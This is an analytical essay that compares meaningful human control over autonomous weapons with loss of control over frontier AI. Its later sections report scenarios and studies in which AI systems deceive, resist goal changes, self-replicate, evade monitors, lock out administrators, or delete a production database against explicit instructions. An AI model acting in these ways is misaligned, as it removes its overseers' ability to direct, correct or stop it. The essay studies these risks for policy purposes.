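# Meaningful human control over weapons and loss of control over advanced AI

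## Autonomous weapons and the origin of meaningful human control

Two policy debates concern human control over machines. In one, diplomats, lawyers and campaigners ask whether people keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that can find and attack targets on their own. In the other, researchers and regulators ask whether people could suffer a "loss of control" over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is unclear whether control means the same thing in both debates. Meaningful human control is a requirement that people understand a weapon well enough, and keep enough judgement and power to act, to decide on its use of force and answer for it. Loss of control is a situation to avoid, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Few published works compare the two directly. The weapons debate has involved more than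 ten years of formal diplomacy, and diplomats' needs, including a need for some vagueness, did much to shape its central phrase.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No treaty defines "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS). The closest thing to an agreed description comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of 18 December, describes a LAWS as a set of weapons and technical components that work as one unit and can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" while performing those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. Despite the word "lethal", it also fits if its users only damage objects with it or injure people without killing them. The draft allows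 for later changes and for the exclusion of certain types of system. The whole text was provisional, and no part of it would count as agreed until the group reached consensus on all of it.

Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and shells, is an existing example. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box*, a 2019 article on the law of these weapons, places it among systems whose software selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can abort the attack. If the supervisor does nothing, the system attacks without intervention by a human operator, so it seems to fit the expert group's description. Loitering weapons are more troubling because they spend a long time searching an area for targets, and conditions may have changed between launch and strike.

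The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the users of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will hit, or when and where. Whereas a soldier with a rifle picks a specific target, the user of an autonomous weapon picks a kind of target, an area and a length of time, and sensors and software determine the rest.

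That matters because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, limits how attacks may be carried out. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and attack only combatants and military objects. They must refrain from an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The expert group adds in its draft that these duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", which leaves open how a person is to fulfil them when a machine selects the targets.

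### Article 36 and its phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the article of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In April 2013 the organisation published a paper on the British government's policy on fully autonomous weapons. The paper was one of a series of reports and policy papers that, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, put meaningful human control at the centre of the discussion. Article 36 wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks. Read strictly, this would require more than a commander's decision to deploy a weapon, since one deployment may lead to several attacks.

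Governments were slow to support the pre-emptive ban that other campaigners were calling for, but several took an immediate interest in Article 36's phrase. It was easy to understand, and it had what Amoroso and Tamburrini call "constructive ambiguity". Governments that wanted to ban autonomous weapons could read it as ruling them out, while governments that wanted to keep them could read it as describing what their armed forces already did. The phrase also avoided an argument about definitions. A ban would require states to distinguish autonomous weapons from automated ones, and states with air-defence systems in service had good reason to dispute where the line fell. They could discuss how much control people should have over a weapon without settling that dispute, because the question applies to both kinds.

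The case for meaningful human control was largely the case for a ban on autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini find the same arguments behind both: machines might fail to apply the rules protecting civilians, a court might find nobody with the guilty mind that a war crime requires after an unlawful killing, and human dignity forbids leaving decisions to kill to an artificial agent. A government could accept all of these arguments and still not support a ban. But nobody had settled what meaningful human control required, and in 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini judged the requirement "little more than an empty box".

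The phrase "meaningful human control" still spread. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that states negotiate a binding instrument to ensure such control over the "critical functions" of autonomous weapons, which are selecting and engaging targets. The Stop Killer Robots campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, made the phrase a measure of what a treaty should achieve. When a conference of the convention's members in December 2021 ended without a mandate for treaty negotiations, the campaign complained that states had missed the chance to draw legal and moral lines that would "ensure meaningful human control over the use of force".

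The ICRC has taken up the idea in its own words. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, spoke to the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026, and the ICRC (2026) published the speech under a title opposing any weapon that would put warfare "beyond the limits of human control". In a working paper of August 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature (such as a tank, but not a house that soldiers are using). The ICRC does not ask for a blanket ban, and according to AP's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), neither did the joint appeal it made with the UN that month.

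### The talks in Geneva

The weapons convention restricts or bans weapons that its members regard as excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and in 2016 the states parties decided to set up the expert group, which began work in 2017.

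The group agreed easily only on general principles. In 2018 it adopted a principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on lethal force, but agreeing on human control was harder. At an earlier stage of the talks, Russia and the United States objected to any mention of human control as a critical issue for discussion, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an account by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the process.

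The group's successive mandates show how slowly negotiations progressed. In 2021 states told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". According to Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, experts did not regard this as a mandate for substantive work on binding law. The task for 2024 to 2026 was more definite. The group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature (UN, 2025). States would therefore draft the content before debating whether it should be legally binding.

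The group's last session under that mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Diplomats told Reuters that most countries there supported the draft report, but that the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). American diplomats formally approached at least six governments about the text. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a transcript of its chair's later remarks to states (UN, 2026). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) presented the agreed definition of these weapons as a first step towards treaty talks.

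Advocates of a treaty were less pleased with the report. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, calls it heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Human Rights Watch also favours a treaty, but its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) is milder, saying that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

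The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which began on Monday 16 November, was to decide whether to open those negotiations. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it do so, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers such as the European Union, and delegates carried on informally to get around its veto, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico and NPR.

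Løvold describes how the text changed over the week. Early on, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Friday's draft spoke of a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. During the night the treaty's supporters gradually gave up the word "protocol" and were left with an instrument of "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three both had been removed, and the conference ended with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

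The Associated Press also reports the verb "elaborate", a 2028 target date, and no commitment to binding rules. Stanciuc adds that government experts will report back in 2028 and that the resulting rules could be binding or optional. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

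The Swiss reading has some merit. States used the same verb in 2021, but they applied it then to "possible measures" and now apply it to an instrument. Still, a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed states to bargaining over a treaty, while this one lets them write a text and postpone deciding its legal force. A government that does not want a treaty has given up very little, because it can withhold its consent again in 2028.

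### Who wants a treaty, and why

Because the convention works by consensus, no vote records how many states want binding rules, and the available figures are counts of what governments have said. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's tally halfway through the conference. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), put the number at "some 100". Neither figure should be compared directly with the convention's 128 members, because some of the support may come from countries outside the convention, which have no part in its consensus. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, of which 66 belonged to the convention.

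These states and their allies argue mainly that autonomous weapons are unpredictable and that rules are needed soon. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots warn that the weapons may behave in ways their users do not foresee and make fatal errors. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Reuters reports the use of AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists told the Associated Press that a narrower class, drones that choose and strike targets independently, has been used only in select instances and is not widely deployed. Supporters of a treaty see this limited use as a reason to hurry, since rules are easier to agree on before armies depend on the weapons the rules would forbid.

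On the other side, the United States holds that international humanitarian law already provides a framework for warfare, and it prefers something closer to guidelines. Le Poidevin reports that Russia, India and Türkiye support that position, and Reuters lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan and South Korea also resisted binding rules. France and Germany took positions in between. France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" that need not be a binding protocol. The Associated Press gives another reason for Russian and American resistance, which is that both countries are developing such weapons and want more freedom to do so.

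A treaty on autonomous weapons could add to existing humanitarian law, although nobody in Geneva disputes that this law already applies to them. In their December 2025 draft, the experts provisionally agreed that states may not use such a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. If so, a weapon that nobody can control well enough to use lawfully is already unlawful, and a treaty that only repeated this duty would add little. But such a general duty leaves each government to judge how much control is enough, and shared rules could narrow that discretion. Some proposals also go beyond present law. Combatants are lawful targets, so the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly would forbid attacks that an army may now carry out. Those who oppose that ban because they think existing law suffices must therefore mean that they do not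 want the extra restriction.

Løvold urges states that want binding rules to look for another forum. The obvious candidate is the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. But its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", which disappointed Stop Killer Robots.

Opponents of a treaty have been careful about the word "control". In UN-transcribed remarks on the expert group's final report, Türkiye stated that its references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control of a weapon. The adjective "meaningful" has also lost support. The experts' 2025 draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and a side event at their last session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament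 office.

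## What makes human control over a weapon meaningful

In April 2016, diplomats in Geneva received a briefing paper meant to explain Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), by Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. It follows that someone has to be involved and understand what they are doing, but the premises don't establish how much they must understand or how near to the strike they must be in time or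 distance.

### Four elements of control

Roff and Moyes treat technology as a tool for turning a user's intention into an outcome in a particular setting. To control a weapon, the user needs accurate information about the outcome she wants, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate. She can know how it works only if it is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that she can, for instance, find out what goals it was pursuing when it acted. Control also requires that somebody start the weapon while this information is still current, and that there be a way to intervene in time. Finally, there must be accountability, so that others can find the responsible person afterwards and people take more care beforehand because they expect consequences.

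These elements enhance control, so control is a matter of degree. Predictability depends on the setting as well as the machine. The same weapon is harder to predict over a wider area, for a longer time or in more complicated surroundings, so a commander might make up for a crude sensor by using the weapon for only ten minutes over open sea. Roff and Moyes admit that how much control is "enough" is a political choice.

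Article 57 of Additional Protocol I puts duties of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer that the law expects human judgement on each attack, at the tactical level. On their reading, a general's order to begin a campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. But nobody has fixed how large an attack can be. It can include several strikes on several objects, and a government might describe a week's hunt for tanks across a province as a single attack. Roff and Moyes reply that the need for control should itself limit what counts as one attack. That looks circular, since they define control by reference to attacks, but the circularity could be avoided by limiting an attack to the area and period about which the commander knows enough to predict what the weapon will hit.

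### The expert group's control clause

The draft on which the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed in December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed five measures by which states should ensure it:

- A person within a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
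- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or neutralises itself.
- Users keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The draft report of July 2026 appears to have kept the substance of the first four as paragraph 36(a) to (d), based on the summary in Human Rights Watch's statement to the September session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The draft still included limits on time and space, so the serious loss was the removal of the restriction to military objects.

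The report that the group adopted in September leaves out still more. A week later, its chair told states that it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and that it specifies how people exercise them, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Paragraph 36(d) retains the measure on mission parameters. Türkiye stated for the record, according to the UN transcript of 4 September, that this measure does not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within parameters that a person has already authorised. But Human Rights Watch reports that references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed.

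Those last four qualities are close to Roff and Moyes's first element. Removing them does not make an unpredictable weapon lawful, since a commander who must anticipate a weapon's effects still needs it to be somewhat predictable. The chair also pointed to a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect, but that test is looser, and a manufacturer would find it harder to turn into a specification.

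The name of the requirement changed as well. Digital Watch describes a draft of November 2024 that would have prohibited weapons operating without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025 the text put judgement before control, and it stated that both were needed instead of prohibiting weapons that lacked them. The chair had also moved the requirement from the section on existing law to the section on obligations specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. "Context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary with the weapon and the situation. Canada, for example, understood it to include direct or indirect control, before or during an attack. Some flexibility is unavoidable, but "context-appropriate" does not obviously imply a minimum, as "meaningful" did. The ICRC kept the older phrase in the title of a statement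 issued during the November conference, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

At the September session the chair proposed "control and human judgment", which applies "human" only to judgment. The debate is recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. Britain answered that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs, and that the law cannot do without human judgment. Israel welcomed the change because the old pairing was easily read as requiring continuous control over a weapon in operation. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both nouns. The chair's wording prevailed. Under it, a timer or a geographical boundary in the software can count as control if a person has judged it sufficient.

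The ICRC took a fairly similar position, telling the session that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but that humans must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The sharper disagreement was over whether the listed measures are compulsory. The ICRC regarded all of them as a minimum, with details that vary from case to case, while Canada did not think a state had to meet all of them. If a state can choose among the measures, it can satisfy the clause with a deactivation switch and no limit on the area or duration of the weapon's use.

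### The ICRC's two limits

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on targeting people that covers the development or use of any autonomous weapon triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile (the pattern its sensors look for) represents people. The wording echoes the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects them to spread to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals.

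It also adds a limit to objects that are military by nature. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers, then goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes. A tank's status does not change in this way. The December draft used the less exact phrase "military objects", which the ICRC treats as an earlier version of the same restriction.

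Both limits contribute to human control. A commander cannot judge in advance whether a particular soldier will surrender in an hour, so the ICRC would not let her delegate that judgement to a machine. The limits do not remove every such problem, because a tank has a crew and may stand beside a house. The ICRC claims only that they significantly lower the risk. It still proposes a ban on targeting people, which is the subject of its blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026).

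### The American formula

The United States has used different language since 2012, when the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons required that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The Pentagon kept the phrase when it reissued the directive in January 2023. American diplomats have insisted that judgement over the use of force differs from control over a weapon, and that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. For example, a commander may choose the right building to strike and then let the missile guide itself there, and steering the missile closely would not correct a bad choice of building.

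The directive demands more than its best-known phrase suggests. It requires realistic testing, and a weapon that cannot complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request further input. The second requirement is similar in substance to the expert group's limits on duration and area. But the directive is internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite, and the word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon to judge whether its own level of human judgment is sufficient.

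By March 2026, the American delegation in Geneva was refusing the term "human control" and had proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Many delegations rejected the proposed wording as insufficient. They had a point, because good faith is about sincerity. Someone who sincerely trusts a machine she does not understand is acting in good faith, but she is in the same position as the person at the fire button in Roff and Moyes's second premise.

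### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more general definition, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for what they do when their conduct comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. The definition sets two conditions on a system and the people around it. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires that its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who designed or used it, understands what it can do and can answer for its effects.

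Suppose a commander sends a loitering weapon to destroy air-defence radars in a valley. She wants to make the airspace safe for her aircraft and to spare the villagers. After the launch, several families take shelter beside one of the radars. If the weapon responds only to radar signals, it will strike, and it fails the tracking condition because its behaviour does not respond to her aim of sparing the villagers. If it can detect the families and break off, it satisfies the condition in this respect, even though nobody intervened. The tracing condition depends on what people knew. A commander whose training covered the weapon's inability to detect people can be held responsible for sending it. But suppose the manufacturer had assured her that it could detect them, while its engineers knew of the defect but did not know that anyone would use the weapon near a village. Then each person knows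 only part of what matters, and perhaps nobody knows enough to satisfy the condition.

This account explains why control need not involve a hand on a switch, but it is difficult to say which reasons are "relevant". A weapon that responded perfectly to a commander's wish to massacre a village would track her reasons, so the relevant reasons must include moral and legal ones that she may not share. Humanitarian law supplies part of the answer in war, but a weapons inspector would still struggle to test whether a machine responds to those reasons in untested situations.

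### Three cases

An operator who receives targets from a machine and approves each within seconds does not have meaningful control under Roff and Moyes's premises if approval is all she contributes. Her knowledge of the target matters more than her speed. An officer who has watched a building all day may need only a second to confirm that the machine has picked the right one, but a full minute would help him little if he knew nothing about the building. The American formula gives a less clear answer, because the design does allow her to exercise judgement and the dispute would be over whether a few seconds is "appropriate". Her superior might satisfy the tracing condition if he set the pace and knew how often the machine was wrong.

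The expert group's clause may not apply to her. The September report keeps the test of whether a system can engage a target without an operator's intervention, as the lawyer Aurel Sari records in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A system that cannot fire until she approves seems not to meet that test, however little thought she gives to approving. The chair partly closed this gap by telling delegates that the test depends on a system's capabilities, so a weapon that could fire without approval would remain covered even if its users always required approval.

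By most of the definitions, the crew of a ship with an automatic missile defence have a better claim to meaningful control than the operator who approves every target. A gun such as the American Phalanx can detect an incoming missile and fire without anyone approving the target. Singapore told the expert group that threats in air defence may arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. But the crew know what surrounds the ship, turn the system on when they expect an attack and can turn it off. The gun covers a small area and engages objects that are military by nature. Roff and Moyes accept that timely intervention may be a matter of picoseconds and may come from another system, and the American directive exempts supervised defences of this kind from its special senior review.

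That verdict depends on how the crew uses the gun. If they leave it on for a month in a busy strait, with civilian aircraft overhead, their information goes out of date and their control weakens, even though the machine is the same. The case also makes it difficult to require control over individual attacks, because the crew can't make a fresh decision before every salvo. They can decide once only if the whole period of alert counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes need this broader reading of "attack" to permit the gun, but it is the kind of reading they hoped to restrain.

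In a scenario from West Point, the US military academy, a strike kills six noncombatants. Whether humans had control depends on what they knew and decided beforehand. The deaths alone do not show that control was missing, because humanitarian law permits some incidental harm and people in full control can commit crimes. If the commander expected some civilians to be nearby, judged the likely harm proportionate, and the weapon hit its intended target, she had control, and a court can examine her judgement. If the weapon misidentified a minibus as an armoured vehicle in a way that nobody could have anticipated, she lacked control over its effects. If testers had seen the same mistake and not reported it, the error is traced to them under the tracing condition.

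It is hardest to hold someone accountable for an error that nobody foresaw or intended. Roff and Moyes write that a commander is liable for negligence towards subordinates only if she had "effective control" over them and one of them committed a crime. They add that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness in hostilities. Investigators could therefore establish exactly how the six people died and still find nobody who could be convicted. A control requirement helps mainly by identifying someone before the launch who must know enough to answer for it.

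### Objections to the concept

Critics say "meaningful" is too vague to be law. Roff and Moyes reply that the word only marks work the policy community still has to do, and that people can assess a weapon against their elements before anyone fixes an exact threshold. They add that an instruction to obey existing law is no more precise, given how far a government can stretch the meaning of "attack". This fairly answers the charge that the concept is empty, but it is a weaker defence of the phrase as a legal rule, because ten years of work have not supplied the thresholds. The ICRC observed in September that the group's measures set no maximum area or period of operation, and Russia wants to leave the specific forms of control to each state. Humanitarian law already relies on open terms such as "excessive" harm, but armies have had decades of practice in applying them.

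Roff and Moyes place control in three layers, covering design, acquisition and training beforehand, decisions during attacks, and accountability afterwards. Their account therefore avoids another objection, that the concept focuses on the operator and ignores the people who design weapons and plan operations. Britain likewise warned the expert group that focusing too narrowly on one point in a weapon's life would miss important controls. The objection has more force against the September report, which lost its references to design and development. The chair also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. According to the United Nations transcript of that Thursday's meeting, some delegations would not accept "shall", and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

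When control is spread among many engineers and planners, each may do a competent job without anyone understanding how the parts work together. This could happen in the networks Sari describes, where the sensor that finds a target, the software that confirms it and the weapon that strikes it may change from one engagement to the next. Roff and Moyes therefore do not accept control at higher levels as a substitute for judgement over the attack itself.

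Other critics would prefer "human command" as the standard. Commanders state an aim, set limits, delegate and answer for the result, and these critics think they could treat autonomous weapons the same way. Roff and Moyes discuss a similar proposal by the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn, who wants an autonomous weapon, like a soldier, to be subordinate to responsible command. They object that he does not explain how to subordinate something that is neither a moral nor a legal agent. A soldier can understand the purpose of an order, notice when following it would no longer serve that purpose, and refuse an unlawful one. Roff has suggested comparing autonomous weapons instead to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. Their handlers may be guilty of dereliction of duty if they train the animals badly. Command is still useful for establishing who is responsible, and the expert group's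 December draft included a responsible chain of command among its measures. But commanders are legally liable for their subordinates only where they had effective control, so a standard based on command would still need to define control.

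## What loss of control over frontier AI means, and how it differs

Writers on frontier AI also tend to leave "control" undefined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that existing work often does not explain what being in control means, or what people lose when they lose it. These writers instead define the situation they fear, and their definitions differ on how serious it must be and on whether people can still recover from it.

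### The main definitions

Two definitions of loss of control came out of long consultation among many experts. One is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In its loss-of-control scenarios, at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control", and getting it back under control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The other is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that helps AI companies comply with the EU AI Act. The chapter lists four systemic risks that companies with the most advanced models should assess, including the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code adds that this may happen through, for example, deception, self-replication or resistance to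 having goals changed.

The definitions differ on whether a temporary lapse counts as loss of control. Under the EU wording, people lose control as soon as they cannot reliably direct a model, even if they regain control an hour later. The code treats harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse only as a feature that contributes to a risk being systemic, and a risk can qualify without it. Under the international report's wording, an hour's lapse does not count if people regain control easily.

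The report's 2025 edition used a slightly different test, "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, still uses that phrase. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, pointed out that the phrase leaves unclear whether control counts as lost when recovery is very difficult but possible. The report's 2026 edition covers such cases by including recovery that is "extremely costly". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between costly and impossible recovery, and notes that even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction.

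The two definitions lead to different conclusions about a real incident in which an AI coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Stix and colleagues observe that the EU definition seems to apply, because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but the international report's definition does not, because regaining control was simple. They argue against reading the EU wording so literally, because the code also requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the EU market and to be able to spread at scale. This is a sensible reading of the code as a whole, but it makes loss of control depend on the size of the harm, which the definition itself never mentions.

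Definitions also differ on who has to lose control. If thieves steal a model and run it themselves, somebody still controls it, so it is not outside "anyone's" control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) instead defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. Read literally, that could include the theft. Stix and colleagues found that in American defence documents "loss of control" can also refer to an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, in which case somebody still controls the weapon.

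### Three degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research tried to get past these disagreements by sorting scenarios by degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions, and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then placed each scenario on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt, which includes stopping the system from doing more and halting what it has already set off.

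The mildest degree is deviation, which causes limited harm and is easy to contain, as with the deleted database. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper. They put its upper limit at about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold taken from a 2011 US assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, including one in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal after people take the systems offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and all four scenarios of this kind end in human extinction.

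They had no separate way to estimate persistence, so they used the same dollar figure for both scales. The 12 scenarios therefore differ in only one measured quantity, and the exercise gives little help with events that are severe but end immediately, as weapons accidents often do. A missile that kills forty people in a second leaves nothing to contain, and the economic damage would probably be far below $1.4 billion. The scheme includes war only when it is large. One of its examples of bounded loss is an AI system that escalates a conflict until both sides are bombing each other.

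### Active and passive loss

People can lose control of an AI system even if it does not resist them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) summarises the distinction between active loss of control, in which a system behaves in ways that undermine human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both in its definition, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses only the active kind.

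According to the same report, active loss requires a system capable of undermining control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The propensity could come from a person's instructions, but the more common worry is misalignment, in which a system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. In February 2026 the report judged that models showed early signs of the necessary capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, partly because AI agents failed at long tasks. It noted, however, that the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so this part of the judgement was bound to become outdated quickly.

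Misalignment differs from loss of control. Uuk and colleagues explain that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will remain controllable, but good enough safeguards might also keep a misaligned system under control.

Passive loss of control can happen without misalignment. Competition and trust in AI lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as security, intelligence and AI safety, describes how this can happen within a single organisation. As an agent proves useful, its operators read its output less critically, lose track of what it has done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of loss of control when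 they wrote in June 2026, but they gave priority to agents that organisations had legitimately deployed, because such an agent could exceed its intended role without any new capability.

### An attempt at measurement

Since a real loss of control might be irreversible, researchers cannot wait for one to study. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to estimate the risk from behaviour they could test. They ran 13 models through 29 tasks and combined the results into three factors: misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to carry on despite monitoring. They then multiplied the factors:

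loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Multiplying the three factors treats all of them as necessary, so a very capable model with no misaligned motive scores zero. Multiplying also makes the totals small. A model with 0.5 on every factor would score 0.125, which is within the tested models' range of 0.06 to 0.17, so a low total can come from middling scores on all three factors.

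Huang and colleagues checked the score by testing the models on 400 simulated cases, with 20 variants of each of 20 scenarios. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful task and a second AI model, reviewing the record afterwards, did not detect it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For individual pairs of model and scenario, it was 0.57. These correlations mean that the score accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation between models but only about a third of the variation between pairs. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting what a model will do in a particular scenario. Capability alone did not explain the ranking, since GPT-5.2 failed less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro.

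Some of the test prompts pushed the models towards the harmful goal, so failures in those cases may show obedience to a bad instruction more than any motive of the model's own. Each scenario also combined kinds of behaviour that the score had already measured, which makes a correlation less surprising, and 13 models are a small sample. More importantly, a failure that a monitor misses is not yet a loss of control. The international report's definition depends on whether people could have stopped the model once they noticed, which the simulations did not test.

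Earlier experiments have similar problems. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found none that gave strong reason to expect its results to hold in real deployment. They called loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence, a judgement of the evidence's quality rather than a probability. They suspect that no researcher could responsibly run a realistic enough test of the most dangerous behaviours.

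### Five differences

These definitions were written mainly with AI developers in mind, not armed forces. The comparison with meaningful human control and the verdicts on the four cases that follow it are therefore inferences from the wording used for each concept.

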